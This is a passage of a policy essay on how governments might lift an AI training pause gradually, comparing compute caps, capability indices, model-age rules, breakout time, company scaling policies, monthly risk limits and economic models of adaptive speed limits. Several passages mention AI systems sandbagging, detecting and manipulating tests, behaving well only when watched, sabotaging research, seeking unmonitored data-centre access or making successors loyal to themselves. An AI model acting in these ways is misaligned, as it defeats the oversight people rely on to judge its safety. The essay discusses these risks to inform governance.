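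A long pause makes this problem worse. If a company's computing power grew sixteenfold while training was forbidden, 5% of it would equal 80% of what the company had before the pause. To prevent a jump in training compute, a government would have to start with a much smaller percentage or add an absolute limit.

Some commenters on the AI Futures Project's post doubted that auditors could do their job without new laws. METR's access at Anthropic, the best existing example, is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it when an audit threatened to restrict training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right of access. Another commenter pointed out that no US statute mentions compute allocation or capability caps, and estimated that Congress and an agency would need four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. A third replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. The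 AI Futures Project believes the government could require pacing now with little preparation, but its post doesn't identify a statute that would allow this.

### Tested capability

A capability ceiling would limit what models can do, however their developers trained them. The AI Futures Project would instead have the government use capability measurements to adjust the compute minimums, tightening them if models improved too quickly. The group suggests a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

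Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind the index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α determines how steeply the score rises with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The team fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, the method can compare models that have no benchmark in common.

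On the resulting scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, so the index ranks them correctly, while training FLOP probably does not. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, almost exactly the gap between those two. A government could set a ceiling that rose by, say, 0.25 units a year, a little under half that pace.

The team also estimated that better algorithms would add about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stayed the same, with estimates ranging from 0.1 to 0.5. If the central estimate is right, more than half of the usual progress would continue under a flat cap on FLOP. The compute needed for a given capability would fall about sixfold each year, but estimates range from no fall to fiftyfold, depending on which family of models the team used.

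A government that adjusts its limits in response to an index needs to notice quickly when progress speeds up. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. But they also detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of the simulations that had none. An automatic rule based on their method would often tighten limits because of false alarms, so the team recommends treating a signal as a reason to investigate.

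Real measurements can also conflict. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reported that Anthropic's benchmarks showed capabilities growing faster since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up. A government might have tightened its limits if it relied on Anthropic's data, but would have left them alone if it relied on Epoch AI's.

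No single number can represent every ability. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A company could in principle stay under a limit on the overall score with a model that was unusually good at AI research or biology. The AI Futures Project would therefore give more attention to risky capabilities, keep some tests private, and look for models that companies had trained to underperform.

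A ceiling on capabilities is risky as the only limit because a developer can test a model only after training it, and might find that it is already over the ceiling. Aguirre warns that there would then be enormous pressure to use the system, and Barnett doubts that a country could prove to others that it had deleted every copy. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests can miss dangers nobody has anticipated. They would keep training compute as the main limit and use a broad set of capability tests to adjust it. Experts would revise the limit when a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before, and would leave a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

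### The age of models used for research

As an alternative to the compute minimums, the AI Futures Project would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research. Companies could still train newer models and sell access to them. A government could relax the rule by shortening the delay, for example to six months and then to three.

In the group's simulations, this rule allows faster progress than the compute minimums at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. This makes sense because a fixed delay creates a larger capability gap when models are improving quickly. At the rate that Ho and colleagues measured, a nine-month-old model is about 0.4 index units behind the newest one. If progress were three times as fast, it would be 1.2 units behind. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development might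 accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect.

The delay would also give the public access to new models before companies used them to automate their own research, so society would have more time to respond. It would postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself.

Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety work would be useful, but companies could exploit them. Readers of the AI Futures Project's post also pointed out that it can be hard to tell when a model has finished training. They worried, too, that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment.

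The Institute for Progress suggests a related approach that sets thresholds on the automated research activities most likely to cause severe harm. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move compute and staff to serving customers, developing applications or making further automation safer. The group thinks capabilities could still improve much faster under this approach than they do today. It has not yet specified which activities the thresholds should cover or how high they should be.

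A rule about model age does not limit the use of stored hardware. After a two-year pause, every existing model would be old enough for research, and a company with 16 times its former compute could use all of it for training on the first day. The company would then have to wait nine months before the new model could help build the next. To work as a way out of a pause, the rule would need to be combined with a compute cap.

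### Breakout time

A limit could also depend on how long it would take to get from the permitted level to a dangerous system. Arms control experts call this breakout time. The former nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least one year away from a bomb. In September 2026 an advocate of an AI pause proposed a similar standard. Governments would set the limit so that a skilled team with ample resources would still need at least two to three years to build a gravely dangerous system. Such a system could improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack.

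The target is long because any estimate will be uncertain. If governments aim for three years and the true figure is one, they still have some time to detect a violation and respond. If they aim for one year, they might have only a few months.

Breakout time depends on both models and chips, so a government could permit stronger models if it allowed each company less hardware. It could also lower the limit, for instance after someone published a more efficient training method or released a powerful model for anyone to download. Under this standard, the limit could keep rising only while getting from the permitted level to a dangerous system would still take long enough. That time might shrink faster than expected, because researchers can use each new model to help build the next. Getting from 80% of the way to a dangerous system to 100% would probably take less time than getting from 60%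 to 80%.

By its author's estimates, the proposal would require giving up some existing AI capabilities before any limit could start to rise. The author thinks AI may be only one or two years from full self-improvement, and would consider destroying the weights of GPT-6 and some of Anthropic's strongest models. Barnett's doubts about proving deletion apply here too. Governments also could not recall the models that anyone can download, which are only six to eight months behind the leading ones.

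Breakout time is also much harder to measure for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, and the work needed to enrich another kilogram is known. For AI, they would have to rely on forecasts, which differ widely. Within the AI Futures Project alone, median estimates for the arrival of the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030. That spread is as large as the safety margin the proposal is meant to provide.

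Breakout time is therefore more useful for choosing a limit than as something inspectors could enforce directly. To control the first jump after a pause, a government would still need an absolute limit on training runs or chips. It could then adjust that limit based on tests, and slow automated research with rules on compute shares or model age.

| Quantity | How a government raises the limit | Main strength | Main weakness |
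|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | Permit larger runs | Developers can estimate it before training | Misses gains from distillation and inference |
| Chips held | Permit more chips or more production | Covers every use of compute | Untracked chips; also restricts customer service |
| Share of compute for capability research | Lower the minimums for customers and safety | Companies keep earning revenue | Loosens as total compute grows |
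| Tested capability | Permit higher scores | Closest to what models can actually do | Results come only after training |
| Age of models used for research | Shorten the delay | Slows progress most when it is fastest | Does not hold back stored hardware |
| Breakout time | Permit more while enough time remains before danger | Takes account of both models and chips | Depends on disputed forecasts |

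## Tying each increase to safety conditions

Governments can end a pause on a date set in advance, or when somebody shows that development is safe enough to resume. They can also raise the compute limit in steps and demand new evidence of safety before each increase. A fixed date is easy to enforce and lets companies plan, but it arrives whether or not researchers have made progress on safety. A safety condition avoids that problem, but nobody can predict when developers will meet it, and chips and algorithms accumulate in the meantime.

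Ending the pause when a single condition is met can also cause the sudden jump in compute that a gradual increase is meant to prevent. Suppose the cap is set at the largest training run feasible when the pause begins, the largest feasible run quadruples each year, and developers meet the condition after three years. Runs up to 64 times the cap would then become legal at once. Regulators would have based their decision on models trained within the cap, which are a poor guide to a model trained with 64 times the compute.

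Suppose instead that each successful finding raises the cap fourfold, and that developers must then wait six months before applying again. If they pass every time, the first four findings raise the permitted run to 4, 16, 64 and then 256 times its original size. The fifth, two years after the first, raises it to 1,024 times, which catches up with the feasible run. No single increase is larger than fourfold. The steps have to be larger than a doubling because the feasible run itself doubles every six months, so doubling the cap at each step would only keep pace with it.

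The six-month holding period gives developers time to train models at the new size, test them and see how they behave in ordinary use. Each decision to raise the cap is then based on evidence from models one step smaller than the ones it would allow. A right to reverse lets the government lower the cap again if those models turn out to be dangerous. Lowering the cap stops new training runs above it but doesn't affect models already trained, so the government would also need the power to take those models out of service. Missed steps shouldn't accumulate. If developers fail the safety conditions for two years and then pass, allowing all the missed steps at once would cause the sudden jump in compute that gradual increases are meant to prevent.

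Holden Karnofsky's *We're not ready* (2023) proposes an early version of this idea. Karnofsky, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, would prefer a global pause if everyone shared his views. The pause would end once people knew how to develop AI somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk, and resume before the risk rose above that level. He thought the world might need decades of pauses, or of small increases with pauses between them. He also worried that governments might pause only large training runs and then accept safety measures that looked good but were insufficient, after which progress might be extraordinarily fast.

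Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks it is misleading to imagine one pause in which researchers make a lot of progress on safety, followed by a return to the old race. He favors applying restraints again at each new level of capability, with standards developers have a realistic chance of meeting.

### What existing proposals require

Three published texts attach conditions to a limit on AI, but none restricts how far the limit may rise once the conditions are met.

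Andrea Miotti's *Taking control* (2023), addressed to governments before the UK's AI Safety Summit, proposed two thresholds. Above the higher one, 10^24 FLOP, only a single international research body could train models. Between that and a lower "danger threshold", which the paper doesn't quantify, companies could train a model if they convinced a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Smaller models would face no new rules. Countries would meet at least once a year to discuss changes to the higher threshold. Governments would build an emergency system for halting training runs and withdrawing models, and test it every few months. In one suggested drill, a government would work with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

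Under this plan, companies would have to prove safety in advance, as operators of nuclear plants do. Miotti's examples of suitable evidence include a convincing case that a model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and proof that bypassing its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. But the paper concedes that experts do not yet know how to demonstrate this kind of safety. It also predicts that new algorithms will make models of any given size more powerful, so the yearly meeting might well lower the threshold instead of raising it.

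The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, has broader conditions. The signers want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the signers, described this as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a moratorium in the usual sense. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement on 22 October 2025, and the full text is in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

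The one-sentence statement does not specify how to measure scientific consensus or public support. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A similar poll could measure public support, but the result might change from month to month, and governments would have to decide whether to restore the ban if support fell. Companies could keep improving weaker systems under the ban, so less delayed progress would accumulate than under a general pause. But if the ban ended all at once, developers could build systems as far beyond human ability as their chips and methods allowed.

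The most detailed text is a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, and ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the cap that Aguirre suggested. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only training methods on an approved list. Developers could also train existing models further, using up to 10^23 FLOP. A technical body would monitor permitted runs and could order a developer to pause any that showed worrying capabilities.

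The same body could change the thresholds, based partly on tests of models that developers had trained within the rules. The body's director could change a threshold immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and each would have a veto. The veto would protect the treaty from short-lived pressure to relax it, but it would also let either government block a restart that every other country supported.

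The draft treaty would remain in force indefinitely. It sets out stages for entering the halt but no stages or date for leaving it. Scher and colleagues suggest some possible conditions for lifting the halt: a record of alignment researchers solving problems over many years, agreement among experts that their methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to carry out the development. They think the halt could last for decades and that five years might not be enough. The treaty would restrict research into better algorithms, which would reduce the progress stored up during the halt, but factories could keep making AI chips under supervision, so the hardware gap could be enormous after ten or twenty years.

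### Company policies as conditional pauses

Some developers have written their own safety conditions. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer specifies what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. A company that followed such a policy strictly would pause when its protections were no longer adequate and restart once it had improved them enough.

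Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) argues that these policies are a better kind of pause. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, wrote that people who want a pause presumably have some idea what should end it, and should campaign to have that condition written into the policies. He argued that companies would accept this more readily than an immediate pause because the strictest conditions would apply only to future models. Karnofsky liked the policies because people who disagreed about how close the danger was might still agree that certain findings would justify a pause. Both wanted governments to follow with regulation, and METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

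Miotti objected that such policies let development continue until tests show that a model is dangerous, whereas in other high-risk industries the company must first show that its plans are safe. Miotti also objected that companies would judge their own compliance and could abandon their commitments if they decided that a competitor was being reckless.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. One reader of Hubinger's post later pointed out that the second version weakened this promise by letting Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold. On 24 February 2026 the company removed the unilateral commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible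 Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the protections it plans to adopt regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry needs, and says it cannot commit to adopting the second group on its own.

Anthropic eased its safety restrictions partly because of competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A single company might also be unable to provide some of the protections Anthropic had planned for more capable models. The research organisation RAND has described a standard of security against the most capable state attackers, but says nobody can currently meet it.

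The tests had also been less conclusive than the company expected (Anthropic, 2026). In the case of biological weapons, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A stepwise restart would have the same problem if its holding periods were shorter than the studies needed to justify the next step.

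Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make a similarly strong case, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic had issued three further versions by 26 May.

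In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Karnofsky disagreed with the premise, saying in an interview that a promise to pause regardless of what others did had never been the point of these policies. Another reader who returned to Hubinger's post concluded that voluntary policies were not "pauses done right", but that policies required by regulation, perhaps international, could be. That conclusion fits what happened at Anthropic, which dropped its commitment to pause after less than two and a half years, before it ever had to pause.

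### A monthly limit on risk

The AI Futures Project regards its rules on compute shares as an imperfect substitute for limiting risk directly. It would prefer a system in which the government appoints several outside assessors and gives them the same access to AI companies that employees have. Each company would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its plans are acceptably safe. The assessors would estimate the existential risk from that company's operations over a set future period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. A company whose average exceeded a fixed maximum would have to change its plans.

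The group illustrates this with a maximum of about 1% a month. It assumes that, at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to get from the Automated Coder to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that this takeoff period would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also assumes that there are three leading companies, and that regulation could reduce the chance of takeover to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

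The post gives only the result, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct. Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries the same independent risk p, the chance of getting through all of them without a takeover is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 54 times. For a total risk of 40%, that chance must be 60%:

(1 − p)^54 = 0.6, so p ≈ 0.0094, or 0.94% a month

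The same method puts the risk of the full-speed takeoff at about 2.5% per company per month. The limit would therefore require each company to cut its monthly risk by a little over 60%.

This reconstruction keeps the takeoff at 18 months, although the limit would probably make it longer. Total risk rises with each additional month, as the next table shows for three companies operating exactly at the limit.

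| Monthly risk per company | Total risk over 18 months | Total risk over 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24% | 36% |
| 1% | 42% | 60% |
| 2% | 66% | 84% |

If the takeoff lasted 30 months, a limit of 1% a month would allow a total risk of 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the government would have to lower the limit to about 0.57%. It could also set a total for the whole period and let companies use it up at different rates. The AI Futures Project expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, so it would set the maximum somewhat above the average.

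The group acknowledges that 1% a month is an enormous risk to permit. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. But the group thinks companies might find it extremely hard to meet even the 1% limit during such rapid change. Companies might need plans for a training run that produced a more capable model than expected, or for a model that tried to gain unmonitored access to a data centre. Assessors would also need confidence that companies would follow those plans.

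A risk limit has some advantages over a compute limit. A company could stay within a risk limit by using a safer type of model that needed ten times the compute, or by spending more on monitoring. A risk limit would give a company reason to withdraw a model that it caught trying to make the next model loyal to it, whereas a compute limit would only slow the next model's development. Companies could also advance faster when they had strong evidence of safety, which would leave more time to work with capable models.

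After a pause, however, the risk limit would prevent a large jump in compute only if the assessors recognised it as dangerous. If they judged that a run 64 times as large carried a risk below 1%, the company could go ahead. A government that doubted they could predict the effects of such a large increase could also keep an absolute cap on compute, and use the risk assessments to decide when to raise the cap.

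### Whether anyone can judge the conditions

Estimates of catastrophic risk are very uncertain. In 2023 Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at 10% to 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and without a major change of course. A monthly limit on risk would require much more precise estimates. If assessors estimated a company's monthly risk at 1% when it was really 2%, the total over an 18-month takeoff would be 66% instead of 42%. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's published risk report, one of the best existing examples of outside assessment, contains no numerical estimates of risk.

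The early steps of a restart may be easier to judge than the later ones. Hubinger thought researchers could already test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, but not whether it would ever try. Anthropic's policy makes a similar distinction for sabotage by AI systems. At first, a developer can rely largely on evidence that its models are incapable of serious sabotage. As the models become more capable, it needs evidence about how they behave and how well it can monitor them.

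Some of Hubinger's readers disputed even the claim about capabilities. Testers would need to be as good at drawing out a model's abilities as anyone who later used it, including people with better tools and techniques. A government could allow for this by setting the conditions for each step well below the level it considers dangerous. It could also retest older models whenever someone found a better way to use them.

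A model that recognises a test might behave well only while testers are watching. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. The better they become at this, the less a good test result shows about how they would behave outside testing.

A holding period helps somewhat, since monitors can look for bad behaviour during months of real use. It would not expose a model that waited to misbehave until it was more powerful or less supervised. Anthropic recommends that, once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated key evidence. For a restart, this would mean requiring more evidence for the later steps and giving less weight to any finding that depends on the honesty of the models being examined.

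The AI Futures Project also expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe, and thinks it would be hard to build an institution that could resist. It worries about governments too. A compute limit applies to every leading company equally, but an official who wanted to punish one company could press assessors to give it a high risk estimate, and the bias would be hard to prove. Stepwise conditions would lower the stakes of each decision, but they would also give companies many more occasions to apply pressure, and by the later steps companies and assessors might treat approval as routine.

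Some conditions could keep a pause in place forever. Carlsmith cautions against demanding formal proof or an extremely thorough consensus before any restart, because a pause has drawbacks and the world faces other dangers while it lasts. He thinks it may make sense to change the standard for approved projects if unapproved ones are catching up. Scher and colleagues think a very long halt is justified because nobody knows how hard alignment is and governments can always shorten the halt if it proves unnecessary.

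The two views disagree less about the first step of a restart than about its end. To decide whether developers may train a model four times as large as an existing one, regulators don't need proof that superintelligence would be safe. They could state in advance what evidence they would accept for that step, and leave the requirements for later steps open until they know more. Another of Hubinger's readers objected that early demands for precise criteria lead researchers to measure whatever is easiest to measure. Regulators could reduce that danger by reserving the right to refuse a step if a model passes every test but shows a new kind of dangerous behaviour.

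### Evaluators inside the companies

Besides test results, outside evaluators who work within a company may be able to see how developers trained a model, how staff use it internally and what went wrong along the way. They could also check whether training had taught a model to appear safer than it was. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could help with this work, since evaluators could wipe the systems' memory afterwards to protect company secrets.

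AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators some access. Many have shared information with METR for its Frontier Risk Report, for which METR could ask them broad questions or have benchmarks run. Anthropic has voluntarily given METR more access, similar to an employee's. The AI Futures Project describes two stronger forms of access. Evaluators could work inside the company instead of just having an employee's laptop, or they could directly check how the company uses its chips, for example by monitoring network traffic. Direct checks might expose users' private data unless the evaluators took technical precautions.

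Access alone would not let evaluators stop a training run. For a stepwise restart, a regulator would need the power to refuse an increase based on the evaluators' findings, and companies could no longer be free to end the evaluators' access. Anthropic's policy already requires that outside reviewers of its risk reports have no financial interest in the company, and says they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. The company acknowledges that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review, and calls its own approach an experiment. The AI Futures Project recommends choosing and vetting evaluators, and deciding what access they will have, before any limit comes into force.

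## A limit that adjusts to evidence and slows where danger is greatest

A regulator who raises a limit as evidence comes in has to decide how high to set it after each finding. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) work out the best rule for this decision in a mathematical model. The regulator in the model does not know whether a new technology is safe, and the firm knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks.

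Society can learn about the technology by scaling it up and seeing what happens, or by keeping it at its current level while researchers study it. Scaling up is risky because it is irreversible in the model, and waiting delays the benefits. The two can also interact. Some side effects may appear only after the technology has existed at a large scale for long enough, and new evidence may change how people interpret earlier tests.

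In each period t from 1 to T, the firm chooses a technology level ℓ_t no lower than the previous one. The technology is either good or bad. Raising the level increases society's payoff, v, if the technology is good and reduces it if the technology is bad. The firm's payoff is g(v), where g is an increasing convex function and g(0) = 0. Convexity means that the firm gives more weight to gains than society does, or less weight to losses. This would be true of a firm that captured an outsized share of the benefits or bore only part of the harm.

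The regulator may use any mixture of taxes, subsidies and bans. An adaptive speed limit is a simple rule of this kind that sets a maximum level, L_t, for each date. The firm pays nothing if ℓ_t ≤ L_t and faces an infinite penalty, in effect a ban, if it goes higher. The maximum never falls, but how much it rises depends on what the regulator has learned by then.

To find the best maximum, the regulator works out what it would do if it controlled the technology directly. It chooses the path that maximises society's expected payoff, using only its own information:

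E[v(θ, ℓ_1) + β·v(θ, ℓ_2) + … + β^(T−1)·v(θ, ℓ_T)]

Here θ is the true state of the technology, good or bad, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later payoffs less weight. The levels on the best path become the limits L_1 to L_T.

### The two theorems

Let W(φ, F, U) be society's expected total payoff when the regulator uses rule φ, the firm learns by process F, and the firm has preferences U. The regulator knows neither F nor U. The first theorem is that the adaptive speed limit, φ*, gives the best worst-case result:

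min over F and U of W(φ*, F, U) = max over φ of [min over F and U of W(φ, F, U)]

The same is true if the regulator knows the firm's preferences and is unsure only about what the firm may learn.

No rule can guarantee a better result than direct control, because the firm might know exactly as much as the regulator and so have no extra information for the regulator to exploit. The rest of the proof shows that the speed limit does at least as well as direct control against every other firm. If the firm goes all the way to the limit, the result is the same as under direct control, so the harder case is a firm that goes slower.

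There is no tax or subsidy below the limit, so a firm that holds back does so because it expects to gain from holding back. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, given the firm's information,

society's gain from the lower level ≥ (1/g′(0)) × the firm's gain from the lower level

where g′(0) is the slope of g just above zero, a positive number. If the technology is good, holding back costs the firm relatively more than it costs society. If the technology is bad, holding back saves the firm relatively less. A firm that still prefers the lower level must therefore have seen evidence that would persuade society too. The same reasoning covers a firm that waits to keep its options open. Its caution may turn out to be a mistake, but on average it does no harm.

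The second theorem applies when there is a finite number of technology levels. It shows that φ* is the only rule that gives this guarantee and is also time-consistent, apart from rules that differ only in payments that affect nobody's choices. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never has a clearly better alternative later. Formally, after any history h, there is no other rule φ′ for the remaining periods such that

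W(φ′, F, U | h) ≥ W(φ*, F, U | h) for every F and U, and the inequality is strict for some F and U.

Other rules can match the worst-case guarantee, but they must all have the same hard limit, and none may make it more expensive for the firm to reach the limit than to stop below it. A government could, for example, subsidise the firm for scaling up to the limit. But the subsidy might induce a firm with bad news to keep going, so a regulator would later want to remove it to make the firm stop sooner. A tax that rose with the technology level would not match the guarantee, because it might deter a firm from scaling up a beneficial technology.

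An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), makes it clearer why a ban is needed at all. It considers only learning by scaling, and describes a danger it calls weak optimism. A firm that sees no disaster grows steadily more confident, always just enough to continue, although a regulator with the same information would stop. If harms grow faster than benefits as the technology scales up, the possible loss without a hard limit is unbounded. The pattern is plausible for AI, where years without a catastrophe might reassure a developer without showing that the next model is safe.

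Time-consistency also matters for a restart, because a schedule is of little use if the government will later want to abandon it. The theorem is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only a regulator whose aims stay the same. A new government with different aims, or a regulator under pressure from companies, might still abandon the limit.

### A two-period example

Suppose the technology can be at level 0, 1 or 2, and there are two years. If it is good, society gains 1 unit a year at level 1 and 4 at level 2. If it is bad, society loses 1 unit a year at level 1 and 12 at level 2. The regulator thinks there is a 75% chance that it is good, and a year of study will settle the question. The firm counts gains in full but only a third of any loss. To keep the arithmetic short, payoffs in the second year count as much as those in the first. (The numbers are invented.)

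| First-year choice | Total if good | Total if bad | Society's expected payoff | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0, then go to 2 if good | 4 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Go to 1, then go to 2 if good | 5 | −2 | 3.25 | 3.58 |
| Go to 2 at once | 8 | −24 | 0 | 4.00 |

Without regulation the firm would go straight to level 2. Society does best with level 1, so the limit for the first year is 1. In the second year it rises to 2 if the study finds that the technology is good. Otherwise it stays at 1, since nobody can undo the first step.

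Now suppose the firm runs a private test before it starts, and the result lowers its estimate of the chance that the technology is good to 30%. Going to level 1 would add 0.3 to its expected gains and about 0.47 to the expected losses it counts, so it stays at level 0. Society's expected loss from level 1 would have been 1.4 and its expected gain 0.3, so the firm's decision avoids an expected net loss of 1.1 units. If the estimate had fallen only to 50%, the firm would have gone ahead, although society would have been better off waiting. The limit can't prevent this because the regulator doesn't know about the test.

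Learning by scaling would change the rule. If reaching level 1 revealed the answer immediately, the regulator could let the firm continue to level 2 in the first year when the news was good, which would raise society's expected payoff to 5.5.

The best first-year limit in this example depends heavily on how likely the regulator initially thinks it is that the technology is good. Below 67%, the best limit is zero, which is a pause. Above 88%, it is level 2, which is no restriction. A gradual increase is best only between those two values. Real estimates differ far more than that range. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a study of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme risk from AI differ by a factor of about 100.

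### What the model leaves out

The theorems describe how to construct a limit but do not give a numerical rate. To calculate one, a government would need to quantify the benefits and harms at each level of AI and how fast it expects to learn about them. The model also does not require small steps. In the example, good news raises the limit from 1 to 2 in one step. A smooth ramp is the best path only if the evidence arrives gradually or if each level reveals something about the next. Designers who worry about the overhang for other reasons would have to add a maximum step size.

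The 2024 paper models only one firm, and represents an arms race by making that firm more willing to take risks. That may be adequate if the regulator controls all the competing firms, but it does not cover a foreign rival outside the limit, whose progress would increase the downside of waiting. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms explicitly, but its safety threshold advances at a fixed rate regardless of what anyone learns.

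Enforcement in the model is also perfect, because the regulator observes the level of the technology exactly and the infinite penalty deters every firm. A real regulator would have to infer that level from compute or test scores, which measure it imperfectly.

The assumption that steps cannot be reversed is reasonable for published research and for model weights that anyone can download. It is less accurate for a model that runs only in its developer's data centres, because the developer can switch it off. If governments could reliably reverse a deployment, early steps would be less dangerous, and the best limit might rise sooner.

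The model also assumes that the firm is at least as willing to take risks as society is. A company that delayed a useful product to protect its existing business would not fit this assumption, and the delay could do harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend their model so that a bad technology can become good over time, at a rate that stays the same or falls as the technology's level rises. This extension is particularly relevant to AI because safety researchers might make a dangerous technology safe while a limit is in force. The regulator then has a second reason to wait, and an adaptive speed limit that accounts for this possibility is still the best rule in the same sense.

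They do not claim that governments should impose a limit now. In hindsight, they consider the 2023 call for a six-month pause premature, because more powerful systems have since caused no significant harm and people have learned a lot from them. They leave open where to set a limit, who should decide, and how to enforce it.

### Where a ramp should be slow

Even if governments agreed on the length of a ramp, they would still have to choose its shape. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast different sectors of an economy should adopt a risky technology while society learns about it. It finds that the best path is gradual and convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and then speeds up.

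In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), Felipe Calero argues that progress should instead be slow in "critical windows", the ranges of capability just before AI becomes seriously dangerous, where preparation is most effective. Different risks may have different windows. For misalignment, the window might open when models are similar enough to the dangerous ones for researchers to run realistic experiments, and capable enough to help with the research.

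The disagreement depends partly on how well evidence from weaker models applies to stronger ones. If experience with one generation is a good guide to the next, confidence can build and the limit can rise faster over time. If each generation brings new kinds of danger, early experience does less to justify speeding up, and the limit should rise most slowly where the danger is greatest.

Calero's main objection to a short pause is that it may add no time inside the window. Suppose effective compute would normally grow tenfold a year, and the window runs from 1 to 3 orders of magnitude above today's models. Suppose also that developers can catch up fully when a restriction ends. This is the worst case; Calero expects them to make up only part of the lost progress.

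| Policy | Enters the window | Leaves the window | Years inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Year 1 | Year 3 | 2 |
| Two-year pause now, then no limit | Year 2 | Year 3 | 1 |
| Growth at half the normal rate inside the window | Year 1 | Year 5 | 4 |

After the two-year pause, developers jump straight to the middle of the window, so they spend half as long in it as they would have without a pause and leave it on the same date. The slow cap doubles the time in the window. But by year 5 it has also created an overhang of 2 OOM (a factor of 100), so the government cannot simply remove the cap unless the preparation has worked.

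A larger overhang makes the limit harder to enforce, because reaching the forbidden level becomes cheaper and the reward for cheating grows. Calero therefore wants to maximize useful time in the window and minimize the overhang. One way to end the pause would be to keep raising the limit slowly until it exceeded the largest feasible training run.

A pause inside the window would do better than an early one. If it began in year 2 and lasted two years, developers would spend three years in the window, although they would then jump past the end of it. But nobody knows where the window is, and people may not recognise it even when they are in it. A pause that comes too early stops progress at a point where preparation achieves less, and keeps researchers from learning where the danger begins. Even a well-timed pause may have diminishing returns, because at some point researchers need stronger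 models to make further progress. Calero therefore prefers a cap that rises at a rate the government can adjust.

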